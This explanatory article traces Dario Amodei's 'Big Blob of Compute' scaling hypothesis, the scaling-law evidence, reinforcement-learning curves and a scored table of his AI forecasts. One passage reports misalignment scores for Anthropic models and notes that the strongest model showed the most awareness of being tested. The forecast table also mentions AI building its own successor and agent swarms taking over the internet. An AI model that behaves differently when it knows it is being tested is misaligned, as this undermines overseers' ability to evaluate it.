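# Dario Amodei on scaling: the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, the 2023 Dwarkesh Patel interview and the forecasts since

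## The Big Blob of Compute hypothesis and where it came from

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he trained in physics and biology, worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and left OpenAI in December 2020 to start Anthropic with several colleagues.

Since about 2017, Dario Amodei has held that a few basic inputs supplied in very large amounts, chiefly computing power and data, determine how capable an AI model becomes, and that clever techniques matter comparatively little. He calls this the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. He wrote it up in a document that he showed to few people, and described its contents to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*.

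### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Language models learn to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, and loss measures how badly they do it. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3.

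A scaling law is a measured relationship between loss and compute, data or parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), when most of them were at OpenAI. Amodei was a co-author and guided the project. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076 for parameters, D^−0.095 for tokens and C^−0.050 for compute, provided that neither of the other two inputs limited performance. The network's proportions had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40.

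With a compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by about 0.71, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much. These figures describe one dataset and the models of 2019, and researchers have since revised both the exponents and the advice on how to divide added compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model and data should grow at the same rate, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. Later work kept the shape of the curve, which is smooth and predictable, with each further gain requiring a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

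### From speech recognition to GPT-1

Amodei told Patel that his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017. It began at Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he joined Andrew Ng's AI group in November 2014 with no background in machine learning. The group's task was to build the best speech recogniser it could, and it had plenty of data and chips. Amodei changed one thing at a time. He added layers to a recurrent neural network (RNN), a kind of network that reads a sequence step by step. He trained it for longer and watched for the point where it began to overfit, or memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. He also added new data and repeated it fewer times. The results improved so regularly that the trends made a big impact on him, as he later told Big Technology. At the time he assumed that this regularity was specific to speech.

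Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that a model will improve at any task if it has good data and enough room, and if its developers avoid bad numerical choices. He joined OpenAI in 2016, after ten months at Google, and saw the same pattern in the company's work on the video game Dota and then in robotics. Many people treated robotics as a counterexample because progress was slow. Amodei thought that robotics was only short of data, and that the usual trend held within the data available.

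Language removed the shortage because there is a great deal of text, and next-word prediction needs no human labelling, since the text itself contains the answer. The task also requires a range of abilities. A model needs arithmetic to finish "two plus two equals", and to continue a story in which Chuck takes away an object while Mary is out of the room, it needs some grasp of what Mary still believes. GPT-1, the language model that Alec Radford built at OpenAI, convinced Amodei. With a little extra training on a particular task (fine-tuning), the same model could be adapted to translation or tests of logic, which put it, in Amodei's phrase, "sort of halfway to everywhere".

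Amodei has given different accounts of when he became sure. A month after the Patel interview, in a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, *Improving AI* (2023), he named GPT-2 in 2019 as the decisive moment. Given five English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would translate a sixth, though badly, without having been trained to translate. In February 2026, in Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said his confidence in 2019 had been about fifty-fifty. The idea may well date from 2017, but he seems to have become convinced of it later.

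### Seven factors, listed twice

Amodei had not published the document by August 2023, though he said he "probably should" for historical reasons. There appears to be no public copy as of December 2026, so what is known of its contents comes from his memory. He described it in two interviews two and a half years apart, and the lists he gave differ slightly.

| Factor | August 2023 | February 2026 |
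|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, with a broad distribution |
| Length of training | No | Yes |
| Objective function | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetries | Yes | No |
| Numerical conditioning | Yes | Yes, counted with normalisation as two |
| One more | Forgotten | None |

In 2023 Amodei said there were four core factors but listed five: parameters, compute, data quantity, data quality and the objective (or loss) function. He then said he would add three more, named two, and said he had forgotten the seventh, although he had already listed seven. He also said there could as easily be five factors or nine, so the exact number matters little.

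The 2026 list leaves out model size, but this changes little. Kaplan and colleagues approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so compute and training length together determine model size, and both lists describe the same budget. The 2026 list also leaves out symmetries, which is a more significant change.

What goes wrong without each factor? With too little compute, a large model cannot get through its data. With too few parameters, extra data stops helping; Amodei compares parameters to a bucket and data to the water. With too little data, a large model overfits, and Kaplan's team estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Cutting training short leaves a model worse than its size allows. (Length is the least clear-cut item, because the same team found that on a fixed compute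 budget the efficient choice is a very large model stopped well before it has finished improving.)

Training data can be poor because it is too narrow. GPT-1 learned from a small body of literary text, mostly fan fiction as Amodei remembers it, and did not handle other kinds of writing well. GPT-2 did better after training on web pages that OpenAI collected from Reddit links. The objective function defines what training rewards or penalises. If it is too limited or rewards the wrong thing, Amodei said, "you won't get anything", however much compute is used. Next-word prediction is one objective that keeps producing better results as models grow. In 2026 he added reinforcement learning (RL) as another, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards good results.

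Symmetries are regularities built into a network's design. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same filter at every position, so once it has learned to recognise a cat in the centre it can recognise one in the corner. A network without that symmetry has to learn each position separately, and learns slowly or fails. Conditioning concerns how the numbers inside a network are scaled. If they are badly scaled, the adjustments made during training can explode or shrink to nothing. Amodei's example was Adam, which makes these adjustments more effectively than plain stochastic gradient descent.

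The date of the document is also uncertain. In 2023 Amodei could not remember whether he wrote it before or after the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In 2026 he dated the hypothesis to 2017 and said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it. But OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. He may have meant the model as it existed inside OpenAI, since he also spoke of Radford working on it in 2017. GPT-1 is itself a transformer, so if the document came after GPT-1, it also came after the transformer and cannot count as a prediction of it.

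### Why compute has to flow

In 2023, Patel objected that Amodei was presumably thinking of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an improved kind of RNN) when he wrote the document, and that scaling those up would not have produced Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. Perhaps the progress credited to scaling also depended on an invention.

Amodei replied that the hypothesis already allowed for the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, so it can use earlier text only through what that memory retains. A transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context. Extra compute improves predictions only if the network can access the relevant information, and Amodei said LSTMs "close you off to the distant past". He described compute as something that has to flow, and the LSTM as blocking it. He more or less agreed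 with Patel's suggestion that, on this view, better algorithms remove obstacles rather than make the blob itself more powerful.

Kaplan and colleagues found direct evidence for the diagnosis when they trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more preceding text to use.

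Amodei's reply could make the hypothesis fit almost any outcome. He granted that nobody recognises a blockage until they need to clear it, so any successful invention can be described afterwards as having cleared one. But he also made two claims in the interview that measurements can bear on. He said that the slope of the scaling curve "would be different" with an LSTM or an RNN, and that another invention as important as the transformer was possible but would speed up progress "probably not by that much".

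### How much the methods contributed

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models at lower cost, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In it he described improvements in method as "compute multipliers". If a $10 million training run solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, a twofold multiplier gets the same result for $5 million. He wrote that leading companies regularly find small multipliers (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (2x) and occasionally very large ones (10x). A 2020 paper from his team had put the combined gain from algorithms at about 1.68x a year. He guessed that the figure had risen to about 4x, apparently including gains from hardware and engineering efficiency.

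At 4x a year, three years of better methods are worth 64 times the compute. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel in 2026 that cleverness and technique don't "matter very much". Amodei's answer is that companies spend the savings on smarter models, so the multipliers move them faster along a curve that scaling still defines. That may be right, but it leaves a weaker claim than the slogan, namely that no single trick is indispensable and small ones arrive steadily enough to treat as background. His 4x is at least a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The reviewer's own best guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

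*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gave an early estimate that the transformer contributed a modest part of this progress. It found that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using about seven times the compute, or 20% of nine years' algorithmic gains. That estimate came from comparing existing models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers side by side at a range of sizes, and got a very different result.

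The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gave a factor of 352, compared with the team's estimate of 3,360 for all improvements together. Because multipliers compound, the team compared their logarithms, which put the move from LSTMs to transformers at 72% of the total. Correcting Kaplan's advice on how to balance model size and data made up roughly another 16%, if developers had in fact been following that advice. Most of the other refinements the team tested were worth less than a factor of two each. A transformer without the components added later improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

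These experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters per model, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions depend on extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. If the result holds, Patel was right about the importance of the invention. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1x a year, so a factor of 352 equals about four years of growth. The largest models of 2023 used far more compute than the models in that comparison, which would widen the gap. Amodei was right about the slope, since a design that obstructs compute should carry a penalty that grows with compute. His guess that another such invention would add little looks doubtful, because the last one added a lot.

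Data is the other large contributor, and there the evidence supports his list. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and J. Han trained small models on every pairing of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times. The comparison starts after the transformer arrived, so it omits the largest design change, and it scores models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training from breaking down as models and clusters grew. Amodei had given Patel a very similar answer three years earlier. Gundlach's team, for example, found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using plain stochastic gradient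 descent with batches of more than 128 examples, although in their measurements switching to a better optimiser saved less than half the compute.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei describes his hypothesis as basically the same as one that the computer scientist Rich Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. His argument is historical and rests on the falling price of computation. He singles out search and learning as the methods that scale, but does not list the inputs a system needs or say how much data it requires. The two men differ most on symmetries. Sutton includes them among the things researchers should stop building in, while Amodei in 2023 counted the right ones as a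 condition of success. This difference is small, since Sutton accepts that modern vision systems keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Sutton has since become a critic of language models and, unlike Amodei, does not regard them as an application of his lesson.

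## Why scaling works, what it predicts and what could stop it

Patel opened the 2023 interview by asking why a model becomes intelligent when developers apply enough compute to a wide enough range of data. Amodei said that nobody knows and called scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact". He then offered an explanation that he described as hand-waving.

### A long tail of patterns

Text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. A small model learns the common ones, such as which parts of speech tend to follow which, and each tenfold increase in scale lets it learn more of the rarer, subtler correlations. Amodei took the idea from physics, where power laws often describe effects of this kind.

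A short calculation shows how a long tail could produce a scaling law. Suppose the kth most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.076, and a model learns patterns in order of frequency. Once it has learned n of them, the rest make up a share of the text proportional to n^−0.076. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, loss follows the curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, and each tenfold increase in parameters cuts it by about 16%. But the exponent was chosen to match the measured curve, and the calculation doesn't explain why n should grow in proportion to parameters. Amodei said the smoothness of scaling was the part he found least clear.

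He also mentioned work by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, on the dimension of the data manifold, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions. Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma argued in 2020 that text or images may vary in only d independent ways. A model with N parameters can divide that d-dimensional surface into about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a straight-line approximation within each patch, its error shrinks as the square of the width. Loss depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then mean that language varies in about 53 independent ways. The theory accounts for a smooth curve with slow gains, but it is hard to check for language because independent estimates of d are rough.

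### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's average loss to several significant figures, but they have much more trouble predicting when it will learn to add or write code. Amodei compared the first task to forecasting the climate's averages and the second to forecasting the weather on a particular day.

Amodei used arithmetic as an example of how accuracy can rise suddenly even though the probability of the right answer has been climbing for a long time. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 sums, and each step up in scale multiplies its probability of getting a sum right by ten, starting from one in a million. The expected number of right answers goes from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100, and then nearly 1,000. The score is still only 1% after four steps, then rises to 10% on the fifth and nearly 100% on the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the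 probability rises in a straight line throughout.

This helps with forecasting only if somebody measured the ability beforehand and the line stays straight. Amodei did not claim to know what happens inside the model. A weak circuit for addition might be getting stronger, or the model might have one that works badly.

Amodei did not expect values to emerge from scale. Predicting text teaches a model facts, including facts about what people value, but it doesn't determine what the model itself should do. "There aren't bits for that," he told Patel. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that Anthropic scored four models from the same round of later training for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. Better prediction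 may therefore help a model absorb the values that developers later train into it, which is compatible with Amodei's view that values have to be trained in. Kaplan regards the evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

### From loss to capability

The measured scaling laws describe how loss falls as computing power grows, with diminishing returns. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. Taken literally, the published laws don't predict that. His conclusion requires a further claim about how much a given drop in loss improves capabilities.

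Amodei had given Patel part of an answer in 2023. He said the curves were already starting to bend, as several companies' model cards showed, but that each remaining bit of accuracy matters more. The last bits might separate a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist. Some bending is expected, because text is partly unpredictable and loss therefore has a floor above zero, which Hoffmann's team estimated at about 1.69 for its data. Total loss flattens near the floor even if the part above it keeps falling as a power law. Amodei didn't say whether he meant this kind of bending or something worse. He did say practical performance was rising "relatively linearly", a more modest description than the one in his essay.

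Outsiders could not check any of this at the frontier until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

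| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Small drops in loss seem to go with large gains in score. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, loss fell by only 15%, while the score rose by 39 points. But loss is a poor guide to how well the finished model performs. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has a lower score than o3 despite its lower loss. Most of that difference comes from RL, which happens after the loss is measured. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

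The conversion rate also seems to change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

One way to bridge the gap would be to find a conversion between loss and task performance that held over several generations of models trained with similar RL. Calling progress "exponential" also requires a scale with a natural unit, such as how long a task takes a skilled person. Points on an index have no such unit, so a straight line on the index could correspond to an exponential in something else, or to no exponential at all. I find Amodei's claim easier to defend if it means that, over time,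 spending on compute has grown exponentially and capability has risen by a fairly steady amount each time that spending multiplied by the same factor.

### The stopping points of 2023

Patel asked what Amodei would blame if progress stalled before AI reached human level. Amodei named two practical limits, data and compute. He thought developers could find or generate more text, though on a naive view the supply was close to running out. Companies might also use up all the available compute and find that it wasn't enough. He thought neither limit was likely to stop progress.

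The other two explanations were more basic. Developers might have the wrong architecture, or next-word prediction might be the wrong objective. The objective could be wrong because loss is an average, and in a computer program a few rare tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose a 1,000-token program depends on one token, and a model gives the right choice a probability of 50% instead of 99%. The average loss rises by less than 0.001, but the program fails about half the time. With enough cases like this, noise could obscure the training signal that matters.

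Amodei's fallback was reinforcement learning, which lets developers reward what they care about. He expected it to be slower because someone has to design the reward.

None of the four had stopped progress by December 2026, though the compute limit has turned out oddly. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心. Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he says now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. This fits awkwardly with a hypothesis that puts raw compute first. Amodei can reply that the compute has moved from the final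 training run to the research behind it, but that makes the hypothesis harder for outsiders to test.

### Reinforcement learning as a second curve

In 2023 Amodei did not expect training for longer tasks to need much additional compute, though in 2020 he had thought that a model of that period might need as much reinforcement learning (RL) as pre-training. The first results fit his 2023 view. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. But later models came closer to his 2020 view. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had caught up with pre-training.

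By February 2026 he was describing RL to Patel as a second scaling curve. Performance is log-linear in training, he said, meaning that it rises by about the same amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor, and Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. Patel remarked that RL had no publicly known scaling law. In fact Khatri and colleagues had published one four months earlier, and it has a different shape:

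R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems a model solves after compute C, R₀ is its starting share, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The curve is S-shaped, but its middle looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale, so a company could honestly report a log-linear trend.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. So RL can be predictable, as Amodei says. But for a given model and dataset, more compute can't raise performance above the ceiling, A, which depends on the method. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most other changes affected only how fast a model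 reached its ceiling. The precision result is good evidence for one item on Amodei's list, numerical conditioning, and it shows that a fault of this kind can lower the ceiling as well as slow training. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so levelling off in one run need not mean levelling off in general.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated it.

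They also offer a theory of why RL curves have this shape. They treat reasoning as picking a strategy and then carrying it out, and they assume RL mostly changes which strategies the model picks. As valid strategies go from rare to dominant, performance follows an S-curve, and any short stretch of that curve is roughly a straight line. The proof assumes a single training problem and a fixed ability to carry out each strategy, so it only sketches the mechanism. Their measurements partly agree with the theory. The average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

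Gains from RL also require very large increases in compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimated how large in November 2025, using the slopes of OpenAI's own charts. On a mathematics contest, letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while getting the same gain from RL training took about 10,000 times the compute. Ord estimated, more roughly, that a gain equivalent to one full GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Companies could achieve the early gains only because they started with almost no RL compute. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds little to the total, but once RL matches pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected another jump or two before further RL scaling required large increases in total training compute.

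His slopes come from a few benchmarks at one company and assume a fixed training method. He also assumed that pre-training had stalled, but the loss figures for 2026 contradict this. The cost argument still counts against any forecast that simply extends the RL line.

### How much data a learner needs

People learn from far less data than models do. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a person encounters perhaps hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions to trillions. He estimated that the models were also a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the brain, if parameters correspond to synapses. He compared this mismatch in sample efficiency to the anomalies in nineteenth-century physics, but doubted that it mattered in practice.

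Sutton thinks it matters a great deal. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models start in the wrong place. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so a model gets no signal during use that its output was wrong. Models are also trained on examples of what a person did, which are rare in ordinary life. Animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Sutton expects systems that learn this way to overtake language models, which he thinks rely on human knowledge like the earlier methods that lost out in his "Bitter Lesson".

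Patel objected that models trained with RL had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they could evidently pursue a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, and that a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world from experience. This answer is weaker than his point about learning after deployment, because RL does reward consequences and developers have since extended it well beyond mathematics.

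Patel put a version of it to Amodei in a February 2026 interview|S8. He asked why companies would pay for custom-built environments to teach models Excel or a web browser if the models had the core of human learning.

Amodei replied, among other things, that developers don't use these environments to cover every skill, just as they don't choose web pages to cover every sentence. He said the aim is variety, so that the model generalises, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Narrow training fell far short of that in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training on mathematics helped with some outside tasks and hurt others, and two models trained on identical data often moved in opposite directions. This is roughly what one would expect from his comparison with GPT-1, so the results leave open whether broader training will solve the problem.

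Amodei argued that training falls somewhere between human evolution and an individual's learning in its sample efficiency. A brain starts with structure from evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. The comparison is useful, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store anything close to a training set. Evolution must therefore have passed on mostly a way of learning, which is close to what Sutton says the models lack.

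Amodei's strongest reply concerns in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its prompt without any change to its parameters. A coding model can read an entire codebase at once, while a new employee might take months to learn it. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job, and thought that it might be enough, together with broad training, for what he calls powerful AI. Patel countered that code is a special case because the codebase already records most of what a worker needs to know. His own video editors spend months learning his tastes, which nobody has written down.

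Context length is also a problem. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about eight working days to read a million words, so six months of experience, even if it were all reading, would need a context perhaps 16 times as long. Patel said that models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei called this an engineering problem of training on long contexts and storing them in memory.

Amodei also pointed out in 2023 that people could once argue that models would never reason or program, and that models had since overcome those barriers. This is a fair reason to doubt the next confident claim of a barrier, though it doesn't show that models will overcome that one too.

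### What would count against the hypothesis

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that if a much larger model turned out no better under any architecture, he would blame the next-word prediction objective. But the objective function is on his list of factors, so even that failure would not have refuted the hypothesis. Testing it properly requires fixing the conditions in advance.

One such test is whether RL on a broad range of tasks, with a strong base model and sound numerics, carries over to work that nobody can easily check. In 2026 Amodei called this his one small fundamental doubt, and gave the examples of planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel. He said substantial generalisation was already visible. The hypothesis would be in doubt if that generalisation stopped well short of human performance while compute kept growing, or if a system with a new learning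 method overtook language models using a small fraction of their data and compute.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The main technical obstacle to continual learning, or lasting learning after deployment, is that new training tends to overwrite old abilities. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable", but Cheng and colleagues still found it in ordinary reinforcement learning in October 2026.

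Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that most of the economic value would arrive without it. As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that learns continually in everyday use, but the period he forecast runs until early 2028.

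## The dates Amodei has given, and how they have turned out

Amodei gets his dates by extending a trend and asking what could interrupt it. In February 2026 he told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, with coding further ahead. Progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. In 2023 he told Patel that he saw no immediate logistical or economic obstacle. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, while chips got faster and algorithms improved. He thought the trend was most likely to be interrupted by companies or governments deciding to slow down for safety.

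This method makes it easier to estimate how fast models are improving than when they will reach a given level. School grades aren't evenly spaced, and nobody knows whether the step from a good professional to a Nobel laureate is as long as the step from school to college. In the same 2023 interview, Amodei gave a reason to doubt that a single scale fits every skill. He said that the human range had turned out to be wide and that models were entering it at different times for different skills, which he would not have expected ten years earlier. A date for AI that beats people in most fields therefore depends heavily on the fields where progress is slower.

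The table lists his main forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and one by Anthropic.

| Made | Claim | Stated confidence | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | Models could enable large-scale biological attacks in two or three years | "Could be 50-50" | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Close, by Anthropic's own tests |
| August 2023 | An hour's talk with a model resembles talk with a well-educated person in two or three years | "Could happen" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Broadly met |
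| October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | "Could"; might take much longer | No latest date | Not clearly here |
| January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2027 or not much later | Unsure of the year | About 2027 or later | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | "I think" | June to September 2025 | Met at some companies, he says; almost certainly missed in general |
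| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code in twelve months | "May" | March 2026 | True of some engineers; missed in general |
| March 2025 | Nobel-level models that can do any remote work in two to four years | 70–80% | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| March 2025 (Anthropic) | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | No probability | Early 2027 | A few months left |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI in one to two years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" in the next few years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due |
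| January 2026 | AI builds its own successor autonomously in one to two years | "May" | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due |
| February 2026 | AI does software engineering end to end in one to two years | Very confident | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI in one to three years, or at most ten | About 50%, and 90% | February 2029 and February 2036 | Not yet due |
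| June 2026 | Powerful AI if scaling continues a year or two longer | "Likely" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months | "Could" | March 2027 at the earliest | Not yet due |

### An hour's conversation

In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach roughly human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He chose a fairly low one, that a person could talk to a model for an hour or so and find it basically like a generally well-educated human, and said this might happen within two or three years. He added that models might not yet have taken over most AI research or seriously changed the economy by then.

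In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that he had been right. Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned against expecting this, but he had also said he suspected all the important thresholds would come "within a few years", which is too vague to score.

The best-known formal test is only loosely related to this forecast. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a young, slangy character, and 36% of the time without that character. Five minutes is much shorter than the hour in Amodei's forecast, and the character helped by hiding how much the model knew.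 Amodei predicted that a model would seem educated, which it can do while being easy to spot as a machine. Patel's informal judgement from ordinary use is probably better evidence.

A model can converse well for an hour and still not be able to replace an employee, partly because of length. At 150 words a minute, an hour's talk comes to 9,000 words, which fits easily into a current model's context, but the months of experience that Patel's video editors build up do not. Amodei gave another reason in 2023, saying that a model can speed up research only if it adds something to the work of the best thousand experts, so being better than the average person is not enough.

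### Biological misuse

A week before the 2023 interview, Amodei had testified to the US Senate that models might be two or three years from enabling large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had spent about six months studying the question with specialists, and found that models sometimes supplied the hard-to-find knowledge such an attack needs, but mostly could not. Amodei told Patel that the trend from older to newer models pointed to a real problem in two or three years, though he wouldn't call it certain and said it "could be 50-50."

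Anthropic ranks the danger of its models by AI Safety Level. At level 3, a model could let an unskilled person do things that would otherwise take, for example, a PhD in virology. Amodei said in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the company's models were approaching this level and might reach it that year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in mid-2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

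In the same essay, he wrote that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. In June 2026, near the end of the three years, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared, so he still thought the full danger was a short way off. That is a respectable result for a forecast made at about even odds.

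The forecast is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic made it, ran the tests and decided what counted as dangerous. If Anthropic's safeguards work, outsiders will see no attack whether or not the forecast was right. There is some evidence of attempts. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had disrupted several potential efforts that year to make biological weapons with its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic IPO mints new billionaires*.

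### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't restrict this to any company, so most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general.

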